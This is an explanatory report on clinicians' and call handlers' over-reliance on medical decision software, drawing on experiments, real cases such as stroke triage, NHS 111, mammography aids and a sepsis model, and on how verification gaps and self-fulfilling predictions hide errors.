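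In the American study of respiratory failure, explanations removed little of the harm. Clinicians who saw the biased model's advice without explanations were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than on their own, and those who also saw explanations were still 9.1 points less accurate. Some of the explanations should have been easy to reject. For instance, when the model diagnosed heart failure because a patient was overweight, the explanation highlighted body fat on the X-ray.

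Explanations may be more helpful to people who can judge them, as Zhu and colleagues' small study of clinicians suggested. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, written explanations did not make physicians more accurate than the AI's answer alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 without. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) noted that this difference was not statistically significant. However, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better when they had explanations, even when the AI was wrong. This could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or refer the patient.

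Specialists gained slightly more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), which compared plain AI predictions with predictions accompanied by explanations. In the published version, explanations raised average accuracy among 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. The gain did not depend on their experience. These averages include both right and wrong AI predictions, so they don't show whether explanations helped the dermatologists catch the AI's errors.

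### Training and warnings

The physicians in Pakistan lost a lot of accuracy despite their 20 hours of training, which shows that a course of this length is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Training relies on users noticing when an AI system is misleading them, which may be hard to do while using it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a diagnostic case with a chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using it. Sixty-five improved and 26 got worse, with the largest gains among students who had started with the weakest answers. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as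 more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently could not tell whether their answers had improved.

A warning about the particular case might help more than general advice to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases, three of which included deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from the judgements of three LLMs. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

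This is encouraging, though the range includes effects too small to matter much. The traffic light effectively gave physicians a second opinion from three other systems, so part of the gain may have come from extra information about the case rather than more careful thinking. Errors that researchers insert into ChatGPT's text may also be easier for other LLMs to find than ChatGPT's own errors. If all the models miss the same error, the light could show green on a wrong answer, and physicians who have come to rely on it might check even less.

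### Withholding doubtful outputs

If users can't recognise wrong advice, the system could withhold it. Under selective prediction, software shows its output when it is likely to be right and otherwise tells the user to decide alone. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that users who are told this will decide as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. As in the earlier American study, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software withheld doubtful predictions and displayed a message that the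 model "defers to you".

On the decisions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Withholding the prediction partly restored their accuracy, but they then left more conditions untreated than they did without any AI. This effect was greatest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

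It isn't clear why this happened. The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, much as an emergency doctor might interpret an unflagged stroke scan. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring everyone in the group to confirm, before continuing, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". If misreading was the cause, understanding the rule at the start was not enough to prevent it later. Alternatively, clinicians who have got used to support may hesitate to start a treatment without it.

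The experiment also tested selective prediction under favorable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect system. Real software has to rely on estimates of its own uncertainty, and it will show some wrong predictions because it rates their uncertainty as low. In a hospital that uses this safeguard, clinicians could therefore follow the wrong predictions that are shown and also undertreat patients whose predictions are withheld.

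### Written cases and clinical practice

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that experiments of this kind give a distorted picture of how clinicians use AI. A typical participant reads a case and then accepts or rejects an answer, whereas a doctor in a hospital may follow part of a recommendation or use it as a reason to look again. The doctor may also see the recommendation at a different point, for instance after ordering the treatment, when it can no longer influence the decision. Diagnosis is also only one step in caring for a patient, so a wrong suggestion could still lead a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up visit that improves the outcome.

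Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance but recommend more realistic experiments, such as ones in which radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient.

This objection only partly applies to some of the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan could decide whether to consult ChatGPT and could use other diagnostic resources, and the assessors scored their reasoning as well as their final answer. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study could move a few percentage points towards the AI's choice without accepting it outright. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in both studies, so forcing people to say yes or no does not fully explain the effect.

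The missing clinical context is a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians had only a photograph, whereas a doctor in a clinic can ask how long a rash has been there and examine the rest of the skin. This would sometimes help the doctor notice the AI's mistake, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm to patients seen in person. The objection applies less to the laypeople, because someone using a phone app at home may know whether a mole has changed but otherwise has little more information than the participants did.

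Experiments may also understate the problem. The system was wrong in between a sixth and half of the cases participants saw, which could make an attentive person suspicious. A good clinical system would make errors much less often, and its users would have months to become complacent. An experiment lasting about an hour is too short for users to become complacent in this way, or to learn from patients who come back with the disease that the system missed.

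For these reasons, a figure such as 11 or 14 points does not estimate how much harm a hospital should expect. The experiments do show that wrong advice can cause mistakes the same clinicians would not otherwise have made, which hospital records alone can rarely prove. Sivaraman and colleagues' point about further tests applies mainly to false alarms, because a doctor who wrongly suspects heart failure may order a heart scan and discover the mistake.

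## Cases from medical practice and how long discovery took

Few documented cases outside experiments show both that someone deferred to medical software and that this harmed a patient. In more cases, researchers found, years after a product went on sale, that it performed worse than buyers believed.

A poor sepsis model can stay in use for years even if every doctor ignores its alerts, so late discovery does not prove that people deferred to the tool. The heart monitor, stroke and telephone cases in the table contain some evidence about how people used the output. The mammography, sepsis and colonoscopy cases mainly show how long it took to find poor performance or a possible loss of skill.

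| Case | Users | First use | Recognition | Evidence that users deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home heart monitor | Patients | Unknown | When doctors diagnosed a heart attack | Clear in one of five reports |
| Stroke triage software | Doctors treating possible strokes | First US authorisation in February 2018 | FDA letter, April 2022 | Indirect |
| NHS 111 telephone triage | Call handlers without clinical training | Service began in 2010 | Investigation of one child's death, published January 2016 | Mixed |
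| Mammography detection software | Radiologists | US approval in 1998 | Large studies in 2007 and 2015 | Not from these studies |
| Sepsis model | Hospital doctors and nurses | Unknown | Independent test, published 2021 | None |
| AI for colonoscopy | Experienced specialists | Late 2021 | Before-and-after study, published August 2025 | None (the AI was off) |

An approval or launch is often the only starting date on record. The harm may have begun much later, so the time from that date to discovery is usually the maximum possible delay.

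### Heart attacks during a "normal" rhythm

Of the 266 incident reports about machine-learning devices in the FDA's database between 2015 and October 2021, five concern people who had a heart attack while a home monitor showed "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor records the heart's electrical activity and checks for irregular rhythms. Normal sinus rhythm means the heart's natural pacemaker is setting a regular beat. The beat can stay regular during a heart attack, when a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood.

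One of the five had a complete blockage of the artery that supplies the front of the heart. This person saw the normal result, delayed seeking emergency care and later wrote that the delay had "probably" caused more damage. Another got a normal result from the monitor but called an ambulance two minutes later anyway. A third also sought care without delay. Of the other two, one may have delayed, and nobody knows what the other did.

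The five reports contain one clear case of deference, and the extent of the harm in that case is the patient's own estimate. They also show that bad enough symptoms can outweigh a reassuring result. They can't show how often each happens, especially because anyone who trusted the result, stayed at home and died could not have filed a report.

The monitor may not have made an error in any of these cases. An audit that compared its output with expert readings of the same tracings could therefore find no errors and miss the problem.

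The patients found out quickly, because a hospital diagnosed the heart attack. The manufacturer already knew that the device does not detect heart attacks. It had warned of this in the labelling, and it attributed the incidents to user error. That may be formally correct, but it does little to help the next person with chest pain, who is unlikely to reread the label before deciding whether to call an ambulance. A warning beside the word "normal" on the results screen would be more likely to reach them.

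### Stroke software and the missing flag

In a 2022 letter about stroke software, the FDA raised the concern that doctors might take a missing flag to mean that the patient had no blocked artery. The mistake is similar to the one with home heart monitors, although the doctors knew far more medicine than the monitors' owners.

The first product of this kind in the US was probably Viz.AI Contact. The National Law Review dates its authorisation to February 13, 2018, and the FDA used a route for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. The app analyses a brain scan and texts a stroke specialist if it finds a suspected blockage, while the first doctor reviews the scan as usual. The specialist still has to examine the images on a clinical workstation, and the FDA stated from the start that nobody should rely on the app alone to make or confirm a diagnosis.

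The warning letter followed on April 11, 2022, almost 50 months later. The FDA described no injuries in the letter and did not say when it had learned of the possible misuse. Any misuse could have begun with the first hospital or a few weeks before the letter, so nobody can calculate from the public record how long discovery took.

There is better evidence of the harm the mistake could cause. *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) tested Viz.ai's software on real patients. The software detected all the blockages at the top of the internal carotid artery and 93% of those in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, but only 49% of those in the next segment, where the artery has branched.

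Even so, a doctor who treats an unflagged scan as clear will nearly always be right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a blockage in one of those branches, and the software flags ten of them and raises no false alarms. Ten of the 990 unflagged patients then have a blockage, so the doctor is right about 99% of the unflagged scans and could work this way for months before seeing a patient whose blockage the software missed.

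In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance on AI may come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient when they have very little time. This is one doctor's explanation, but it seems likely for a disease in which a delay can destroy brain tissue.

In July 2023, the FDA added a study to its letter without changing its advice. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) reported that, under certain circumstances, two widely used stroke triage programs had performed worse in local practice than their manufacturers claimed. Lower accuracy is a separate problem from misuse, but it makes misuse more dangerous. It mostly wastes time if a radiologist reads every scan promptly, but the patient can miss treatment if a doctor has taken the missing flag as a diagnosis.

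### Telephone triage

NHS 111 is a telephone line for urgent medical problems that are not life-threatening. According to *To what extent do callers follow the advice*, it began in 2010 to improve access to urgent care in England. Most people who answer the calls have no clinical training. They use a program called NHS Pathways, whose questions lead to a "disposition" (a type of care and a time limit for getting it).

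NHS Pathways uses clinical rules rather than machine learning, but its recommendations are just as hard for a call handler to check. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that the program is not supposed to diagnose. Clinicians are available to support the handler or take over the call.

William Mead was 12 months old when he died of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on December 14, 2014. His mother had spoken to a 111 call handler, and ITV News' *NHS England 'working with sepsis charity' after baby death* (2016) reported that he could have been saved if the handler had realised how ill he was. The official investigation found 16 mistakes. According to Pulse's *NHS 111 'not sensitive enough' to pick up potentially fatal conditions*, these included pressure on family doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics and send fewer patients to hospital. The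 investigation also concluded that NHS Pathways was not sensitive enough to warning signs of sepsis such as a sudden drop in temperature.

The handler probably never suspected sepsis. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they did and then deferred to the program. If the program has no question about a falling temperature, or gives the answer too little weight, a handler without medical training has no particular reason to think it matters. The decision was therefore automated in practice, even though a person was on the line throughout.

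The investigators traced William's care through his family doctors, the ambulance trust that ran the 111 service and the company that ran the out-of-hours doctors. The company had since stopped providing the out-of-hours service, so the investigators had to obtain its records (NHS England, 2016). The findings came out on January 26, 2016, 13 months after William died, and the government apologised in the House of Commons that day (Parallel Parliament, 2016).

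NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) accepted the need to review how well the program detects sepsis. NHS England held back the next release to make changes, including one to a question about whether a small child is severely ill. It began introducing the release on May 9, 2016, almost 17 months after William's death. The weakness may have gone undiscovered for much longer than that, because it is unclear how long it had been in the program. The NHS Pathways team also reviewed other recent incidents involving sepsis in young children, so William's death may not have been the first sign of the problem.

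Incident reports suggest that the problem went beyond one call. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care* (Rees, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined eight years of reports about sick children. Morgan and Muskett summarise the results in *Interactional misalignment in the UK NHS111 healthcare telephone triage service* (2020). Of 659 reports about diagnosis, assessment or referral, 60% came from NHS 111. Across all 659, there were ten deaths and 15 cases of severe harm, though some of these may not have involved NHS 111.

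In some incidents, the handler had chosen the wrong set of questions or used it incorrectly. In others, the questions did not capture how urgent the child's condition was. Either way, local investigators criticised handlers for a lack of critical thinking, although the handlers had no clinical training. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to take the blame for AI in much the same way.

Rees and colleagues recommended better software, and training to help handlers notice when the software's recommendation seems inappropriate. Morgan and Muskett doubt that the training addresses the right problem. They analysed recordings of calls to NHS 111 and found the handler and caller at cross purposes in every phase, from taking the caller's details to agreeing on what to do. For instance, a parent might say a child is "not himself", and the handler has to turn this into an answer the program accepts.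 If the handler picks the wrong answer, the program can follow its rules and still make an unsafe recommendation. Being more alert won't necessarily help a handler who doesn't know which detail of the parent's description matters.

#### How far call handlers defer

*Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (Pope, Halford and colleagues, 2013) draws on 491 hours of observing people use the same kind of program between November 2008 and August 2010, at an emergency ambulance service, an out-of-hours doctors' service and a new urgent care line. Call handlers at the ambulance service had high trust in the program, partly because they knew that clinicians had helped to design it, but they did not always follow it.

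One ambulance handler sent an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman although the program had not recommended one. The woman had trouble hearing and speaking, and had already been through two services. The handler admitted that "sometimes you let your heart rule your head", and added in her defence that she hadn't overridden the program recently. At the out-of-hours service, some handlers left the program before it reached a recommendation and booked a doctor's appointment, because they thought the caller wanted one.

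Neither kind of override required the handler to know whether the program was medically right. The ambulance handler responded to the woman's distress, and the out-of-hours handlers responded to what callers expected. Overrides like these can protect a patient by accident, and in most of Pope and colleagues' examples the caller got more care than the program proposed. They are least likely to protect a seriously ill patient when the caller sounds calm and accepts the advice.

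*Risk work in NHS 111* (2017) reports similar behaviour at five NHS 111 sites in 2011 and 2012. During 356 hours of observation, handlers used interpretation and judgement to make the program work, and they passed some of the risk on to clinicians and callers. So there is good evidence that handlers exercise discretion, but much less that they use it to catch the program's medical errors.

Outcomes give a rough idea of what clinical knowledge adds. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) examined 972,221 calls about children in one English region between February 2014 and March 2017. Handlers without clinical training dealt with about three-quarters of the calls alone. A nurse, paramedic or other clinical adviser joined the remaining calls or called back later.

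| Recommendation | No clinical adviser | Clinical adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 0.9% | 31% |
| Primary care, such as a family doctor | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Ambulance | 5.3% | 2.4% |

Clinical advisers told far more parents to look after the child at home. Yet the odds that the child later entered hospital by a route other than a prompt emergency visit were about 30% lower when a clinical adviser gave this advice than when a non-clinical handler did. Clinical advisers seem to have been better at picking out the children who could safely stay at home, as one would expect of people who can depart from the program for medical reasons.

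The calls were not allocated at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. Handlers may have passed on the calls that seemed likely to end in advice to stay at home, which would explain part of the gap. Lewis and colleagues also can't tell whether the caution came from the handlers or from the program's rules. But their results do suggest that this service more often sends children for care they don't need than misses a case like William's, which can be far more harmful.

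The researchers found these patterns by linking each call to hospital attendances in the following 48 hours and admissions in the following week. Call centre staff without such linked records may never learn what happened to the child. The study appeared in October 2025, more than eight years after the last call it covered.

### Mammography detection software

Radiologists had the training to check the marks that computer-aided detection puts on a mammogram. They were supposed to read the images first, then view the marks and decide whether to call the woman back. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998. By 2008, American radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of screening mammograms for women covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

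Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced computer-aided detection software during this period. Afterwards, the share of women without cancer whom these facilities correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found did not change significantly.

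The results might have improved with time, because facilities have to learn new software and the early products marked many healthy areas. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. They no longer found extra false alarms or any sign of a benefit. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Those who had worked both ways missed more cancers when they used the software, although the size of this effect was very uncertain.

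These two studies compared results with and without the software. They did not record which areas it had marked, so they can't show that a radiologist missed a particular cancer because the software hadn't marked it. The evidence for that comes from the reader studies by Alberdi and colleagues, which used cases with known answers. The findings of the field studies and the reader studies are consistent, but neither group of studies gives the number of American women whose cancer a radiologist missed by deferring to the software.

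Discovery took nine years, counting from approval to the 2007 study, or 17 years, counting to the study that covered digital mammograms. Useful evidence was available earlier, since Alberdi and colleagues had published their experiment on incorrect marks in 2004 and the last mammograms in Fenton and colleagues' study dated from 2002. Researchers still had to collect cancer diagnoses from the year after each mammogram and compare many facilities, because a change from 90.2% to 87.2% is hard for any one radiologist to notice.

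### A sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the electronic record system that Epic sells to hospitals. It calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A doctor or nurse is then supposed to assess the patient and decide on treatment.

Developers often describe such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients the model correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

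The developer had reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83, although another account gives the lower end as 0.73. Wong and colleagues independently tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026). With an AUC of 0.80, the model would give the higher score to the patient with sepsis in about 80 of 100 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, compared with about 63 at the AUC Wong and colleagues found.

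An AUC does not show what staff would experience, which depends on the threshold. At the threshold in the study, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right. These percentages imply the following approximate numbers:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,100 | 6,940 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,800 | 31,510 |
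| Total | 2,550 | 35,900 | 38,450 |

Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert was hardly more informative and gave nurses almost no reason for reassurance, since about 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, compared with 5.4% of those without an alert.

It is unknown whether any nurse did so. The test measured the model, not how staff used it, and the many false alarms could just as easily have led staff to ignore it. The case is one of late discovery, but the figures alone don't show that deference to the model harmed any patient.

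The length of the delay is also uncertain because it is unclear when hospitals first used the model. Wong and colleagues published their results in 2021, about two years after the last hospital stay they studied. By then, many US hospitals were using the model. They had all received it from the same supplier, so a weakness at one could easily have existed at others without any of them knowing.

A good result in a hospital's own test would not necessarily have held at other hospitals. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* also discusses a study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The model scored an AUC of 0.931 on further images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from a third.

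X-rays contain traces of where they were taken, such as scanner settings and the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A model that can tell which hospital an X-ray came from can guess "pneumonia" for the hospital where pneumonia is common. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This was a research model, so it is not a case of harm to patients, but it shows how a model can pass a test at the hospitals that supplied its training data and perform worse elsewhere.

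### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Software can also affect patients whose doctor isn't using it. In a colonoscopy, a specialist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video, and the specialist decides whether each one is real and whether to remove it. Specialists judge their performance partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma.

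Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Specialists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

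The software was off during these examinations, so nobody could have followed its advice or relied on the absence of a mark. If the AI caused the fall, it did so by changing how the specialists worked without it. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it seems unlikely that they lost the ability to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have searched less actively after getting used to the software searching too, which would be closer to complacency than to lost skill. This matters because attention might recover much faster than skill.

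The fall may also have another cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in response to the study that the centres did 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Tired or hurried specialists might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The patients may have differed too, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A before-and-after comparison at four centres can't exclude these explanations, so the study is weak evidence of the effect's size, though it gives good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere.

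The examinations that revealed the fall in detection ended in March 2022, and the study appeared 41 months later, in August 2025. The evidence was in the centres' records throughout that time. To check its own staff, a hospital would have had to keep doing some colonoscopies without AI and count their results separately. If it had used the software for every patient, or combined all the examinations into one detection rate, the AI's help could have hidden the decline.

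## Why outcomes do not reveal the errors to users

If a program keeps predicting that certain patients won't benefit from a drug, and they recover whenever they get it, an attentive doctor should eventually stop believing the program. In two experiments, most physicians didn't learn from outcomes in this way, even though the evidence was complete and immediate, and the evidence in a hospital is usually much worse.

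### Physicians who saw every outcome

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

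The AI's labels were wrong. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

In a second experiment, another 118 physicians did the same task with a drug that had no effect. This time, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating was zero.

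| Drug | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug less often to patients with the low-sensitivity label and rated it as less effective for them. When the drug was effective, they therefore withheld it from people who would have benefited. The physicians given the useless drug also wrongly believed that it worked, and rated it nearly as highly as the effective one.

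The physicians' own choices made the AI look right. In the first experiment, the recovery rate among patients who got the drug was the same for both labels, but physicians gave the drug to fewer of the patients with the low-sensitivity label, so fewer of them recovered. The averages imply that about 19 of the 30 patients with the high-sensitivity label recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 with the low-sensitivity label. A physician who compared these totals would have concluded that the AI was correct.

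In the second experiment, about 21 of the 30 patients with each label recovered, so the total number of recoveries gave no such false support. However, a typical physician would have seen about 16 patients with the high-sensitivity label take the drug and recover, and only eight with the low-sensitivity label. To find out that the drug was useless, the physician had to pay attention to the 25 or so patients who didn't take it, about 18 of whom recovered.

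Physicians' scepticism about AI didn't seem to help. In the first experiment, neither their general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how they used the drug. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same errors among internet volunteers, so medical training doesn't seem to prevent these errors, although no experiment compared the two groups directly.

The task was very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an unfamiliar classification might be sensible in these circumstances, but say the physicians should still have based their final ratings on the recoveries they had seen. This seems right, because deferring at the start is easier to defend than keeping the same belief after 60 results.

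It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the belief in the useless drug. Earlier research found that people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no participants did the task without labels. The difference between the two ratings is better evidence of the AI's influence, because only the label distinguished the two groups of patients.

### Following up only the positive results

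The physicians in these experiments learned what happened to every patient. In practice, staff often follow up only the patients whom the software flags, because a negative result usually doesn't lead to another test.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a tool to screen 1,000 patients a month, of whom 100 are ill. The tool finds 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms. After an update it finds only 60, so it misses 40 ill patients a month instead of 20.

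| | Before the update | After the update | No update, but illness is rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ill patients the tool finds | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Alerts the staff follow up | 170 | 150 | 153 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 40 | 15 |

Staff who follow up only the alerts see the number of alerts fall from 170 to 150, but they don't see the misses before or after the change. They may even welcome having less work. A careful member of staff might notice that the share of alerts that are correct has fallen from 47% to 40%. But nearly the same thing would happen if the tool had not changed and the illness had become less common, as in the last column. Staff would therefore see almost identical figures in a month with 40 misses and a month with 15.

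Researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test seem to detect more of the disease than it does. In the example, staff who calculated the detection rate from the patients they had followed up would get 100% both before and after the update.

Tuberculosis screening has this problem. Software scores a chest X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes a programme in Manila that also took sputum from anyone with symptoms, such as a persistent cough or fever. Checking for symptoms catches some people the software misses, but only if they feel ill. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in rural South Africa in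 which almost 80% of people with confirmed tuberculosis had no symptoms.

Chen and colleagues also describe a large screening project in the Philippines that estimated the effect of raising the software's threshold. The higher threshold would have saved 42% of laboratory tests instead of 25%, but missed 10% of tuberculosis cases instead of 4.4%. A programme like this can count the tests it saves but has to estimate how many patients it misses. In this project, those estimates are uncertain because most people below the threshold never had a laboratory test.

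Independent evaluations can have the same gap. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* tested commercial software on X-rays from a South African survey of 35,191 people. Survey staff had asked for sputum only from the 9,066 people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. The researchers evaluating the software left out untested people who had neither, and acknowledged that some of them might have had tuberculosis. According to Chen and colleagues, different assumptions about untested people in a Lesotho survey changed the estimated share of people with the disease from 0.83% to 2.72%.

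The problem also occurs outside tuberculosis. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that this problem was the most common source of bias in the studies it covered. Researchers generally had a definite diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed. Statistical corrections exist, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found them unreliable when the test missed disease in only a few of the checked patients.

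Following up an alert can also mislead users if the second test misses many cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* studied people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. A single routine sputum test detected only 7 of the 23 who already had the disease. Among the people the software flagged but the routine test did not confirm, 30% to 35% either were found to have tuberculosis on more intensive testing or developed it later. Staff who relied on the routine test would have counted these correct alerts as false alarms.

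### Predictions that come true because people act on them

With selective follow-up, a later test could still find the missed patients, but this is impossible when acting on the prediction produces the predicted outcome.

Suppose a program labels 100 seriously ill patients as beyond help, although 30 of them would have survived with treatment. The doctors believe the program and treat none of them, and all 100 die. An auditor who compares the predictions with the outcomes finds that they match in every case. The records don't show that 30 of the deaths were avoidable, because none of the patients were treated.

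Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, calls such a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome, as it did for these 30 patients, and "operative" if it changes only how the patient dies, as it did for the other 70. An auditor who sees only that all 100 patients died untreated can't tell which deaths were avoidable.

In 2019, Challen and colleagues described how this could happen in cancer care. A system predicts that certain patients will do badly, so doctors offer them palliative instead of curative treatment. Retraining the system on the results would then reinforce the prediction.

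*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example involving extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO machines may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't discover that these patients would now benefit because none of them receives the treatment.

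All of these examples are hypothetical, but there is some evidence of the effect in real patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence their own outcomes, cites research showing that self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival. Doctors can also make such predictions without software, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that AI could make the problem worse, because a system may learn from the results of its own decisions and many hospitals may use it.

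The same article suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This would help, but doctors probably make such exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their records indicate, so those patients' survival would overstate how much treatment could help the rest. A hospital where everyone follows the software would also have few exceptions to learn from.

### When better accuracy means more harm

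van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when a model can harm patients without appearing less accurate. Their main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone decides to limit the treatment to patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

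The following invented figures show the effect for 200 patients, half with each type of tumour. In this example, radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
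| All patients, alive after six months | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's AUC rises because the new rule widens the gap between the two groups and makes survivors easier to pick out.

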